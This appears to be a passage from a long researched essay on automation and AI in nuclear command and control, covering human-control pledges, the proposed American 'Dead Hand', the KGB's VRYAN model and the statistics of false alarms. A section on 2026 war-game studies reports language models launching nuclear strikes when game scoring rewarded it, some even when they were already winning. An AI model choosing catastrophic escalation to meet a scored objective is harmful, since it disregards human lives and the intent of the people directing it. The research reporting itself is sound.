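According to a popular story, President Reagan watched *WarGames* (1983), in which a military computer nearly starts a nuclear war, and asked his senior military adviser whether such a thing could happen. The answer is said to have led to a directive on computer security the following year. Even if the story is true, the directive was about protecting government computers from intruders and did not settle who could order a launch. The 1987 law on missile defences also came after the film, but Congress had a more immediate reason to pass it, because officials had told senators that a computer might have to decide when to fire.

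Wiener's influence is just as hard to find. Like him, Gerard Smith and William Odom objected to unreliable warnings and needless haste, but they were responding to particular military plans and could have reached the same conclusion independently. There is also no known US plan for a launch computer that warnings like his could have stopped.

The clearest claim of public influence is much more recent. Encode, an advocacy group, says it worked with the armed services committees in Congress on a 2024 provision about AI and nuclear weapons. The group is describing its own success, but it at least names a decision and explains how it took part.

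### From practice to promise

For decades governments could have ended human control of the launch decision without breaking a public promise, but in 2022 several of them committed to it in writing. The Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) made human control part of American policy. In July of that year, France, the United Kingdom and the United States jointly committed to it in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons.

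President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on shorter wording in November 2024, published in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Congress then addressed AI in Section 1638 of its defence act for 2025, quoted in the Center for AI Policy's *FY 2025's NDAA Is a Valuable Yet Incomplete Accomplishment*. The General Assembly followed with a resolution in 2025, reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

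| Text | Key words | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| American review, 2022 (Department of Defense) | A human "in the loop" wherever an action is "critical to informing and executing" the President's decisions to begin or end nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
| Joint paper, 2022 (France, the United Kingdom and the United States) | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" national decisions on nuclear use | Information, decision and execution |
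| Biden and Xi, 2024 (White House) | "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The decision |
| Section 1638 (Center for AI Policy) | AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", including "positive human actions" in carrying out the President's decisions | Weapons, the checking of orders, and execution |
| General Assembly, 2025 (United Nations) | A demand that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command, control and communications systems | The whole command system, with or without AI |

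The word "informing" makes the 2022 promises broader than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024. Under the 2024 wording, a computer could assess the warning and recommend an attack, as long as a person made the decision. The 2022 wording also requires people to take part in the critical steps before that decision. But neither 2022 text defines which steps are critical or how much a person must do, so an officer who merely approves a computer's finding might satisfy both. The 2022 promises do not mention AI, so they apply to any kind of automation.

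None of the five texts is a treaty. A later administration can replace a policy review, and Biden and Xi only "affirmed the need" for human control. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024) that the two countries had never made this statement before. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that the official Chinese summary echoed it. New Paradigms Forum dismissed the statement as "low-hanging fruit" because neither leader was likely to give up that control. That is probably true, but a public promise still gives other governments something to cite if a successor disagrees.

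Section 1638 is law, but it is weaker than Encode's announcement suggests when it says the measure "ensures" that AI will strengthen human decision-making. AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in an archive of AI laws, gives the section's title as a "Sense of Congress", and the operative word is "should". Congress was much stricter in 1987, when it forbade spending on certain missile defences that could fire without a human decision.

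### Who has declined to promise?

The General Assembly voted 118 to 9 for the resolution, with 44 abstentions. Russia, North Korea and Israel, which had not joined the 2022 or 2024 statements, voted against it. So did the United States, Britain and France, three years after promising human control themselves. A vote against the resolution is therefore poor evidence that a government wants machines to launch its weapons. The resolution covered a government's entire nuclear command system, which is more than Biden and Xi had agreed to, but China did not vote against it.

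India has accepted the principle of human control over nuclear launches without a binding agreement. On 19 October 2026, its representative told a United Nations committee that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

Wider negotiations have produced little. The latest conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026). Separate talks on autonomous weapons of all kinds ended that November with a pledge to discuss rules for another two years. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reported that about 100 countries wanted regulation and that the United States, Russia and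 Israel were among those opposed.

### Could anyone check the promises?

The 2022 joint paper supported research on verifying disarmament but proposed no way to check its promise of human control. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would struggle to confirm that a person has to approve a launch. That depends on software and procedures that governments hide from their enemies, and engineers could change them after the inspectors left. Western governments watched what was probably a test of Perimeter in 1984 and still did not know whether the system needed a person's approval to launch.

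Governments could partly check each other's promises to keep the launch decision with people. They could describe their procedures to one another or let observers watch an exercise. They could also build in a step that a person must carry out, such as closing a switch that physically connects the launch circuit, and let inspectors examine it. But the inspectors could not be sure that there was no second circuit, and what they learned might help an attacker. A country relying on such a promise would also have to consider whether its rival had any reason to break it.

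### AI in warning and planning

A promise to keep the launch decision with people does not restrict most military uses of AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, former director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, saw a growing international consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or carrying out a launch. He subtitled the article "It's Even More Complicated Than You Think" to warn that this consensus would not settle everything else.

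Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?* reports that General Anthony Cotton, then in charge of American nuclear forces, said those forces needed AI. Mallory Stewart, a former arms control official, treated the combination of AI and nuclear weapons as already done but was less sure what it would mean. So far the Pentagon seems to be moving slowly. Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear operations were "clearly taking a back seat" to uses such as intelligence analysis and planning, though work continued on protecting nuclear command networks from cyberattack.

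Better analysis could make a human decision safer. Before the Cuban missile crisis, American intelligence had photographed the Soviet ship Aleksandrovsk loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later unloading in Cuba. CIA analysts did not connect the pictures until January 1963, after the crisis. The weapons analyst Luke O'Brien cites this case to argue that a computer able to connect such reports quickly would be invaluable. But the computer could also mislead a leader by connecting the wrong reports, and a leader relying on its summary might not have time to look at the photographs.

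### A proposal for an American Dead Hand

Some American strategists still want to go further. Lowther and McGiffin (2019), in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*, argued that the United States might need a response system based on AI that could act on decisions the President had made in advance. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, both specialists in nuclear deterrence, reasoned as follows:

1. Russia and China are developing weapons that are faster or harder to detect, including stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound.
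2. A President might therefore have six minutes at most to make a decision.
3. An enemy who expected to destroy the American leadership or its communications within that time might no longer fear retaliation.
4. A computer could detect the attack, select a response that the President had already approved and send the order in time, so the enemy would have to expect retaliation again.

Lowther and McGiffin considered three alternatives. The United States could make its forces better able to absorb a surprise attack, or strike first when intelligence indicated that an attack was coming. It could also place its own weapons close enough to its enemies to leave them equally short of time, in the hope that they would negotiate. The two writers saw drawbacks in all three but did not insist on the computer. They admitted that AI's failures were "numerous" and that a machine could not learn nuclear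 war by repetition, as another had learned the board game Go. Wiener had made much the same point in 1960.

Their later War on the Rocks article, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, described the system in more detail. A newly elected President would study possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. If an attack came, the computer would find the response chosen for the studied attack most like the actual one, then show it to the President in manual mode or carry it out in automatic mode. During a crisis, the President could switch to automatic and tell the enemy about the change. Advisers to Congress had considered a similar preset response in 1981, and Belyakov, the Soviet arms-industry official, had described a plan that also involved notifying the adversary.

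The strategist Thomas Schelling had written that a more automatic response gives the enemy less incentive "to test my intentions in a war of nerves", as quoted in another article in War on the Rocks. This might deter an enemy, who could no longer hope that a frightened President would back down. But the President would also be unable to hold back if the warning were false.

Shanahan still directed the Pentagon's AI centre when the first article appeared. When asked about it, he replied, "No. We do not", according to Breaking Defense's *No AI For Nuclear Command & Control* (2019). He called nuclear command "the ultimate human decision" and cited the immaturity of the technology. Films affected how people discussed the proposal. Lowther and McGiffin expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove* and *WarGames*, and Field's *Strangelove redux* (2019) made one in its headline. Shanahan disliked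 such comparisons and complained of "Hollywood-driven" hype about killer robots.

*Whither Skynet?* (O'Brien, 2019) challenged the claim that new weapons have suddenly made people too slow to decide on a launch. A hypersonic glider launched from Russia would take longer to arrive than an ordinary long-range missile over a similar route. Cruise missiles fired from submarines near Washington were a real danger, but they had been one for decades. These points weaken the claim, though they do not give a President more time if a submarine is close to the coast.

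O'Brien's objection about data is harder to answer. A Go program receives the position of every piece on the board, but in a nuclear crisis an enemy would try to feed the sensors false information, and fighting might destroy them or the networks that carry their reports. Lowther and McGiffin later proposed requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree before passing on a finding, with a person stepping in when they did not. This would catch some errors, but algorithms reading the same corrupted signal could all be wrong. If they disagreed, a person would have to make the decision in the few minutes that the system was supposed to save.

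Lowther and McGiffin also counted the deaths of many Americans in a first strike among the harms of waiting. Automatic retaliation would not save those people, since the warheads would already be on their way. It could save American missiles, and perhaps prevent further attacks by destroying weapons the enemy had not yet fired. Its main benefit would have to come from deterring an attack, and submarines at sea already do much to deter one, provided that somebody survives to give them an order.

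Their argument about command is therefore stronger. O'Brien suggested mobile command posts, more refuelling for the President's aircraft and sealed letters telling submarine captains what to do if their government had been destroyed. Each would help people retaliate later without relying on a faster automated response.

The pressure Wiener saw remains, although officials and critics disagree about how strong it is. The 2022 American review states that a President would have time to deliberate fully in the most plausible scenarios, and that the United States does not rely on launching under attack. In *The Failures of Biden's Nuclear Posture Review*, the Union of Concerned Scientists welcomed the claim that American forces could withstand a first attack, but pointed out that the existing posture could still leave a President only ten minutes to decide. As long as the war plan includes the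 option to launch under attack, someone can argue that a computer would make a better decision in that time.

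## What happened when computers were asked for strategic judgement?

Letting a computer choose the response to an attack makes sense only if it would choose well. The false alarms of 1979 and 1983 don't test this, because the warning computers only turned signals into reports by fixed rules. Wiener's war-game claim was about machines that learn strategy by playing, and no government is known to have trained one for nuclear war. The closest evidence comes from a computer model that the KGB used to judge the danger of an American attack, and from experiments in which language models played the leaders of nuclear powers.

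### The KGB's score

The main source on the KGB model is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a top-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The US government released it in 2015 with many cuts. According to the Board, the KGB developed the model in the mid-1970s, put it into service in 1979 and named it VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top committee, that it could not assess the balance of power without such a model.

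VRYAN held 40,000 weighted items of data. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the State Planning Committee supplied secret figures on the budget, the workforce, natural resources and currency reserves. The Board did not know the individual items, but reported that they reflected the military, political and economic factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The model expressed Soviet power as a single number relative to American power, which was always set at 100.

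| Soviet score | What it meant |
|---|---|
| 70 | A comfortable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The model's result by 1984 |
| Below 40 | Dangerously inferior to the United States |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The released text also includes a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks, but censors removed the words that might show who made it.

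The Politburo reportedly received the model's results every month. The Board found no sign that the Politburo made contingency plans based on them, and the model apparently had no connection to military plans. But the Board suspected that the leaders took the number seriously, because almost all of them had trained as engineers.

The score measured Soviet strength relative to the United States. KGB analysts treated a falling score as a growing danger, whatever the Americans intended, because they believed that the United States might attack if it ever gained decisive superiority. American growth could also lower the score without any Soviet decline. If the Soviet Union started at 60 and stayed exactly as strong while American power grew by a third, the score would fall to 45 (60 is about 45% of 133), even if the growth had nothing to do with plans for an attack.

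VRYAN's estimate of Soviet weakness may still have been accurate. The Board cited American simulations suggesting that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war aims required. But that was still about 1,500 warheads, enough to make an American first strike suicidal. A model that compared the two countries' total strength could fail to reflect this, because deterrence depends on how much damage the weaker side can still do.

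Soviet doctrine held that whoever launched a massed nuclear attack first would have an overwhelming advantage, which made a frightening score more dangerous. A Soviet alert could also have set off the chain of precautions that Gromyko had warned about in 1958, with the United States making real preparations that Soviet spies would then report. In November 1983, during the NATO exercise Able Archer, parts of the Soviet forces moved to an unusual level of alert. The American officers in charge did not respond, which the Board attributed to good instinct because nobody had given them guidance.

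The evidence that VRYAN influenced Soviet leaders is thin, and no one has shown that its monthly number changed a decision. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) pointed out that the Board, which interviewed more than 75 American and British officials, spoke to no Soviet officials and relied heavily on a defector. American analysts had concluded in 1984 that the talk of war was propaganda, and reportedly still thought so. The National Security Archive concluded that the talk was propaganda but also expressed real fear.

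VRYAN resembled the governing machine that Dubarle imagined in 1948, which would also have relied on economic and political figures. It did not play games or learn from them, but it supports Wiener's more general worry that officials would trust a mechanical technique without questioning its assumptions.

### The first language-model war games

A large language model is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that learns to predict how a text continues from a large amount of human writing. Its makers usually then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The models in these experiments were commercial or freely available. Nobody had trained them to fight wars, and they had no control over real weapons.

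*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes some of the first such simulations, which used five models that are now several generations old. In each simulation, eight copies of the same model governed eight imaginary countries for 14 turns. They could choose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear attack, and Rivera and colleagues told them that their actions would have real consequences. Most of the models escalated, even in a scenario that began without a conflict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Rivera and colleagues warned that the wording of their prompts had probably affected the results.

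In older research, heavily computerised war games led to nuclear use more often than other war games did. One proposed explanation was that the computers did not account for the harms of war that are hard to count, which is the kind of omission Wiener had feared.

The best comparison with people, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), gave language models and human experts the same two-move crisis between the United States and China, with 21 possible actions but no nuclear weapons. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the actions. How aggressive the models were depended on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among advisers or simply asked for a decision. The models also failed to reflect differences in the backgrounds and preferences of the people they were imitating.

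### The experiments of 2026

Three later studies gave newer models more explicit nuclear choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), from King's College London, had models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers against each other. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) asked models to make only the last move of a contest in which the other side had no nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked models multiple-choice questions about 151 situations, half of them crises that might escalate. The team works at a Washington think tank and at Scale AI, which has developed military decision systems for the American government.

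| | Payne | Touchent | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| Number of trials | 21 games, 329 turns | 30 runs for each model, situation and language | About 380,000 answers, five per prompt from each model |
| Choices | 30, from surrender to all-out nuclear war | 11, from passing to a nuclear launch | 5 in a crisis, from no escalation to nuclear use |
| How to win | Gain territory | Control a resource or destroy the opponent | No winner |
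| Nuclear use | In 95% of games | In 0% to 100% of runs | In under 2% of crisis answers |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was tested in all three studies, and its results varied widely with the set-up. When Touchent wrote to it in English, it launched every time. It used nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of Payne's games without a deadline and in all of those with one. When Jensen and colleagues asked what a government should do in a crisis, it recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of answers.

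Part of the gap arises because one study's figure is a share of games and the other's is a share of answers. Payne's games lasted nearly 16 turns on average, and both players made a choice each turn, so each game had about 31 choices. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear attack, a little under half of the games would include at least one. The remaining difference must come from the models, the situations, the rules or the prompts.

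### How the rules rewarded escalation

In Payne's games, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions. A lead of five points won the game outright. The strongest nuclear threats earned less territory until someone had used a nuclear weapon, so players had a reason to use one. The victory conditions did not count civilian deaths, and every game had a winner even though all but one included nuclear attacks.

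This is very close to the victory on points that Wiener described, but Payne wrote it into the rules before any model played. The models also could not simply calculate the most advantageous action, because Payne described the options in words and hid the numbers.

Touchent's scoring was even simpler. A launch destroyed the opponent and won immediately, with no possibility of retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. In one situation, the model's country controlled 55 per cent of the resource, its opponent controlled 10 per cent, and the model's country was going to win without launching. GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek V3.2 still launched in all 30 English runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 never launched.

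The scoring was the same for every model, so it cannot explain these differences. Language affected some models' decisions. Sonnet never launched in this situation when the prompt was in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing associates nuclear weapons more strongly with their victims. In the original English runs, Sonnet did not launch in 12 of the 13 runs where its reasoning included moral terms, but held back in only 6 of the other 17.

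The high launch rates do not show that these models would recommend killing people in a real war. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a game because several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Someone playing a board game might also feel no moral struggle over taking a win that carried no penalty, and Touchent tested no human players for comparison.

### How the prompts pushed

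Payne's instructions sometimes came close to ordering an attack. In one scenario, Payne told each leader that the enemy was about to strike and that "Success requires decisive nuclear action before the opponent can complete their preparations". Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out nuclear war in this scenario, the only time a model did so deliberately. GPT-5.2 also reached all-out war twice, but both times it had chosen a lesser action. The simulation included random accidents that could make a nuclear move more extreme than the player intended.

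No model chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. Payne found this puzzling and somewhat alarming. The models' refusal to concede is partly explained by his scenarios, which included repeated warnings that backing down would lose allies, invite new challenges or destroy the government. He acknowledged that he could not fully separate the effect of deadlines from that of the stories that came with them.

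Jensen and colleagues tested smaller changes to the wording. When they told the models that the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as an option, three of the eight models chose nuclear threats or attacks more often, by four to eight percentage points. Changing which country the models advised had a larger effect. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or attack in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This gap might reflect real differences in strategy rather than bias.

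The models also gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Jensen and colleagues put every prompt to each model five times, shuffling the order of the options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the crisis prompts, and for 24 per cent a model chose a nuclear option on some runs and a non-nuclear one on others. Wiener had advised people to study a machine's rules before handing it a decision, which is hard to do when its answer varies from one run to the next. Consistency would not make a model safe, though, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the most consistent model in crises and the one that recommended nuclear use most often.

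### Was Wiener right about war games?

Wiener's claim about training remains untested. Payne's models could use earlier moves within a game, but nobody retrained them on the results. Their behaviour came from training on human writing, later training by their makers and the game's instructions.

The evidence makes the first half of Wiener's argument more convincing. Even a researcher who understands nuclear strategy can easily build a war game that omits what people value, and several models will choose a nuclear victory when it is unnecessary. But the models did this because they followed instructions, so their behavior is closer to Wiener's story of the monkey's paw than to his learning machine.

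Wiener expected a machine to have only the standard its programmers had put into the scoring, but language models can have others. Claude Opus refused a free win offered by the rules, and GPT-5.2 tried to limit its attacks to military targets even when it was losing, though it showed much less restraint when it faced a deadline. Payne suspects that this restraint came from training on human ratings, but he could not prove it from outside OpenAI.

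Further training on war games might weaken that restraint or leave it intact. To find out, researchers could train two copies of one model on the same game, rewarding both for territory but penalising only one for deaths. They could then compare how often each copy started a nuclear war.

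## Do the false alarms support or weaken the warnings?

The false alarms support the warning against letting a computer launch nuclear weapons, because a simple automatic system would have launched in response to several of them. They are weaker evidence that the world came close to nuclear war, since no computer had the power to launch and people rejected the alarms before anyone ordered a launch. They also do not show that governments can always rely on people. The American officers of 1979 and 1980 could check working sensors, and Petrov's superiors could wait for the radars, but another crew might be unable to do either.

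### Three ways to read the alarms

Those who think Wiener and his contemporaries were right can point out that, between 1978 and 1983, computers in both countries reported nuclear attacks that were not happening, and people had to stop the reports from going further. The causes included test data, a faulty chip and probably sunlight on clouds, and the designers had prevented none of them. Chatham House, the London international affairs institute, concluded that the world "has, indeed, been lucky" and argued that individuals had prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol. On this view, the good safety record is not an argument for automation, because it depended on the people an automatic system would have removed.

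The point about disobedience fits the American alarms poorly, because the officers who compared NORAD's display with the sensors were following procedure. Petrov may have broken a rule about which evidence to trust, but he reported to his superiors.

People who think the warnings were exaggerated argue that a false alarm does not mean war was close. No missile crew received a launch order, and no officer called the conference that would have brought in the President. A war would have required many more people to make mistakes. The French defence analyst Bruno Tertrais (2017), in *"On The Brink"—Really?*, reviewed the close calls since 1945 and argued that none had come close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, wrote that there had arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis. If so, none of the alarms from 1978 to 1983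 posed such a threat.

This is a good answer to anyone who claims that a particular alarm almost ended the world, but it does little to answer Wiener, who worried about machines with the power to act. Decades of experience with computers that could only report an attack cannot show that letting them respond to one would be safe.

Another explanation is that equipment and strategy mattered most. Officers recognised false alarms because they had other sensors, some time to check them, and leaders who did not have to fire at once. Podvig suggests that "perhaps the most important factor" on the Soviet side was the decision not to rely on launching on warning. Operators also knew that their equipment was unreliable, so they tended to treat a strange signal as a malfunction. Judgement still mattered in this account, but these conditions made it easier to judge well. The same officer might do much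 worse with a single screen, three minutes to decide and orders to fire before the first impact.

In the memorandum that Odom forwarded, Brown credited both people and equipment for the outcome in 1979. In a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *The impact of AI on strategic stability and nuclear risk* (2019), the disarmament researcher John Borrie attributed the discovery of the 1979 error to independent sensors, but thought Petrov's ability to consider the context was the key in 1983. The difference makes sense, because Petrov had to judge before a second kind of sensor could help him.

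### Would an automatic system have fired?

One way to separate the role of people from that of sensors is to imagine the same alarms with no people involved. Suppose a government had built one of three automatic systems. The first launches whenever a warning computer reports an attack. The second launches only if two different kinds of sensor, such as satellites and radars, detect the attack. The third launches only after detectors confirm nuclear explosions.

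| False alarm | Launches on one report | Requires two kinds of sensor | Waits for explosions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar site, January 1978 | Launch | No launch | No launch |
| NORAD test data, November 1979 | Launch | No launch, if it reads the sensors directly | No launch |
| NORAD chip, June 1980 | Launch | No launch, if it reads the sensors directly | No launch |
| Soviet satellite, September 1983 | Launch | No launch | No launch |

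The system that acts on one report fails in every false alarm. Its designers could have set a minimum attack size, and a minimum of 100 missiles would have prevented the failure in 1983, when the computer reported five. But it would not have prevented the one in November 1979, when NORAD's display showed more than 200, and a high minimum would also make the system ignore a small strike aimed at the country's leaders.

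The system that requires agreement does much better, though its success in 1979 depends on where it is connected. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, and the simulated attack appeared further along, on the display that combined their reports. A machine connected directly to the sensors would not have launched, but one connected to the display would have received what looked like a complete attack. An engineer could easily have chosen the display, because NORAD's computers were built to combine the sensors' reports.

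Hindsight also makes a hypothetical automated system look more reliable than it should, since anyone can write a rule that rejects alarms already known to be false. In June 1980 the Pentagon's display showed 220 missiles that had supposedly landed already. Officers could see that this was absurd, though no one had told them to look for it. A programmer could add a check for that error afterwards, but the next fault would probably produce a different one.

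A machine that requires two sensors to agree also needs a rule for when one stops reporting. In January 1978 Soviet warning satellites had not yet formally entered service, so a machine that required them to confirm the radar's report would have ignored the simulated attack from China, and a real one as well. In a war the enemy might destroy a radar in the first few minutes. If the machine then does not launch, it fails in the situation its owners built it for. Relying on the remaining sensor would mean launching on one report again, possibly because a power cut looked like an enemy attack.

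An automated system that launched only after detecting nuclear explosions would have avoided all four mistakes. It would be Perimeter without the officers. An accidental nuclear explosion could trigger it, but none of these alarms involved one.

### How much does an alarm prove?

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a second sensor helps so much. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000. A sensor detects 99 per cent of real attacks, and on a night without an attack it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a false alarm. It is easiest to follow what happens over 100 million such nights:

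| | Nights with an attack | Nights without an attack | Chance that an attack is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nights | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| One sensor reports an attack | 990 | About 100,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors report an attack | 980 | About 100 | About 91% |

The sensor is wrong on only one quiet night in a thousand, yet about 99 of every 100 alarms are false. There are so many more quiet nights than attacks that even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. The same result comes from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

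chance of attack after an alarm = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

A second sensor with the same error rates would also report 99 per cent of the 990 attacks that the first caught, or 980. It would repeat only one in a thousand of the 100,000 false alarms, or 100. Both sensors would therefore report an attack on 1,080 nights, and the attack would be real on 980 of them, or about 91 per cent.

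Most people would still find a 9 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war for no reason far too high. But with these figures, an automatic system using one sensor would launch by mistake about once every 1,000 nights, or a little under three years. With two independent sensors, it would do so on average once every million nights, or about 2,700 years.

The result also depends on the chance of an attack before the alarm sounds, which no sensor can measure. If a severe crisis raised that chance to 1 in 1,000 for the night, the same alarm would mean about a 50 per cent chance of attack instead of 1 per cent. Officers in a crisis would therefore have good reason to take an alarm more seriously, but they would also be more likely to believe a false one. Either an officer has to estimate the danger on the night or a programmer has to do it years in advance. Petrov made this kind of estimate when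 he decided that an American attack with five missiles was unlikely.

### Faults that two sensors share

The calculation multiplies the two false alarm rates together, which is valid only if the sensors fail independently. An error in one must make an error in the other no more likely. Suppose instead that some of the false alarms come from a fault that affects both reports, such as an error in the computer that receives them:

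| Share of each sensor's false alarms that affect both | Chance that an attack is real when both report it | Average wait for a mistaken launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | About 2,700 years |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | About 250 years |
| 1 in 10 | 9% | About 27 years |

If one false alarm in a hundred has a shared cause, about 1,000 of the 100,000 will appear on both sensors, in addition to the hundred or so coincidences. Even this small overlap removes most of the benefit of using two sensors. The overlap is also hard to measure beforehand, because engineers would have to know about faults they have not yet found.

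Two sensors can share a computer, a power supply, a training program or a mistaken assumption. The Soviet Union later removed one such shared weakness by keeping a backup satellite at a different angle. The McDonnell Douglas analysts who thought matching false alarms were almost impossible had made a calculation similar to the one in the top row.

### Accidents in complex systems

In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow explained why faults of this kind are so hard to remove. He was interested in systems whose parts interact in ways that neither designers nor operators expect, and in which events follow one another too quickly for anyone to have much chance to step in. In such a system, several small faults can combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow called these accidents normal because the system's structure produces them, not because they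 happen often. Podvig thinks nuclear command and control appears to have both properties.

Adding safeguards does not always help. Borrie, citing Perrow, warned in his SIPRI chapter that backup features make a system more complex and can themselves cause it to fail. Two good examples from the American record are NORAD's routine line checks, which produced the false attack warning of June 1980, and the device that managed BOMARC's backup telephone line.

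The warning systems fit the first half of Perrow's description better than the second. Faults interacted in unexpected ways, but a false report did not lead quickly and inevitably to a launch. Officers had to telephone one another, hold conferences and reach the President, and this delay gave people time to discover the errors. In this sense, Brown was right to tell Carter that the system corrects errors before they "cascade in a dangerous way". An automatic launch system would remove that delay but keep the complicated equipment.

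Plans for a quick launch can have a similar effect without any new computer. According to the National Security Archive, Blair thought that safeguards had weakened once the American war plan included the option of launching under attack in the late 1970s. Officials had previously expected confirmation that a nuclear attack was in progress or had already happened. Critics have similarly argued for taking Minuteman missiles off high alert, because a false warning is more dangerous when the missiles can launch almost instantly.

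Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, applied Perrow's ideas to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been much more dangerous if they had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis in relations with Moscow. According to the National Security Archive, he also thought that the false warnings were symptoms of serious design faults in the command system, but that officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a person with the wrong tape. They had persuaded themselves that the system was "foolproof" and were reluctant to learn from its failures.

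Sagan's coincidence was plausible. In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in an exercise that led to a threat assessment conference, and the faulty chip produced its largest alarm that June. If both had happened on the same night, the satellites would have detected real launches while the displays showed hundreds more. Officers could still have noticed that the numbers and locations did not match, but they could not have dismissed the alarm by pointing out that the sensors had detected nothing.

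He was only partly right about learning. Test data was mistaken for real data again within four months of the November alarm, but the National Security Archive notes that NORAD did not launch fighters during the alarms of June 1980. Much less is known about the Soviet side. Podvig writes that secrecy and divisions between departments limited what people could learn from accidents, and that outsiders don't know whether they learned anything.

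Perrow and Sagan's theory that complex systems eventually have accidents can't predict when a disaster will happen, so forty years without one is compatible with it. The theory is more useful for identifying changes that would make an accident worse, and removing the people who can interrupt a false report is clearly one of them.

### What can a clean record prove?

No false alarm has yet caused a nuclear launch. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how many there have been. Suppose that officers have the same chance of wrongly launching, p, each time they face a false alarm, and that each occasion is independent of the others. The chance that they get through n alarms without a mistake is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that the record does not rule out at the usual 95 per cent level:

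p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| False alarms without a mistaken launch | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 147 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

If officers wrongly launched in response to 45 per cent of false alarms, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance that five false alarms would pass without a launch. Five successes therefore prove very little by themselves. There are other reasons to think that the rate was far lower than 45 per cent, including the further steps that a launch would have required, but these come from knowledge of the procedures.

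The upper bound depends heavily on which conferences are counted. Hart and Goldwater listed four threat assessment conferences between January 1979 and June 1980, too few to show much. They also listed 147 conferences about a possible threat to North America, and counting those would lower the bound to 2 per cent. That rate would still be intolerable with dozens of such conferences a year. Most of those cases were also easy, because the sensors had seen a harmless source of heat and the officers soon realised it. Success in such cases is weak evidence about harder ones, such as a false alarm during a war in which some of the radars have already stopped working.

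The cases are not fully independent either. The same officers handled many of them, following the same rules and habits, so 147 conferences may provide only as much evidence as a few separate tests. They also took place in peacetime, when almost everyone involved expected the alarm to be false.

The record is also biased by survival, because a nuclear war started by a false alarm could have killed the historians who would have written about it. Survivors see a record without such a war whether the danger was small or large. The bias is limited, since even a very large war would probably have left historians somewhere. Smaller mistakes are better evidence because they leave witnesses and paperwork. The fighters and command aircraft that took off on false alarms reveal more about how readily people believed such alarms than the absence of a nuclear war does.

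### How much of it was luck?

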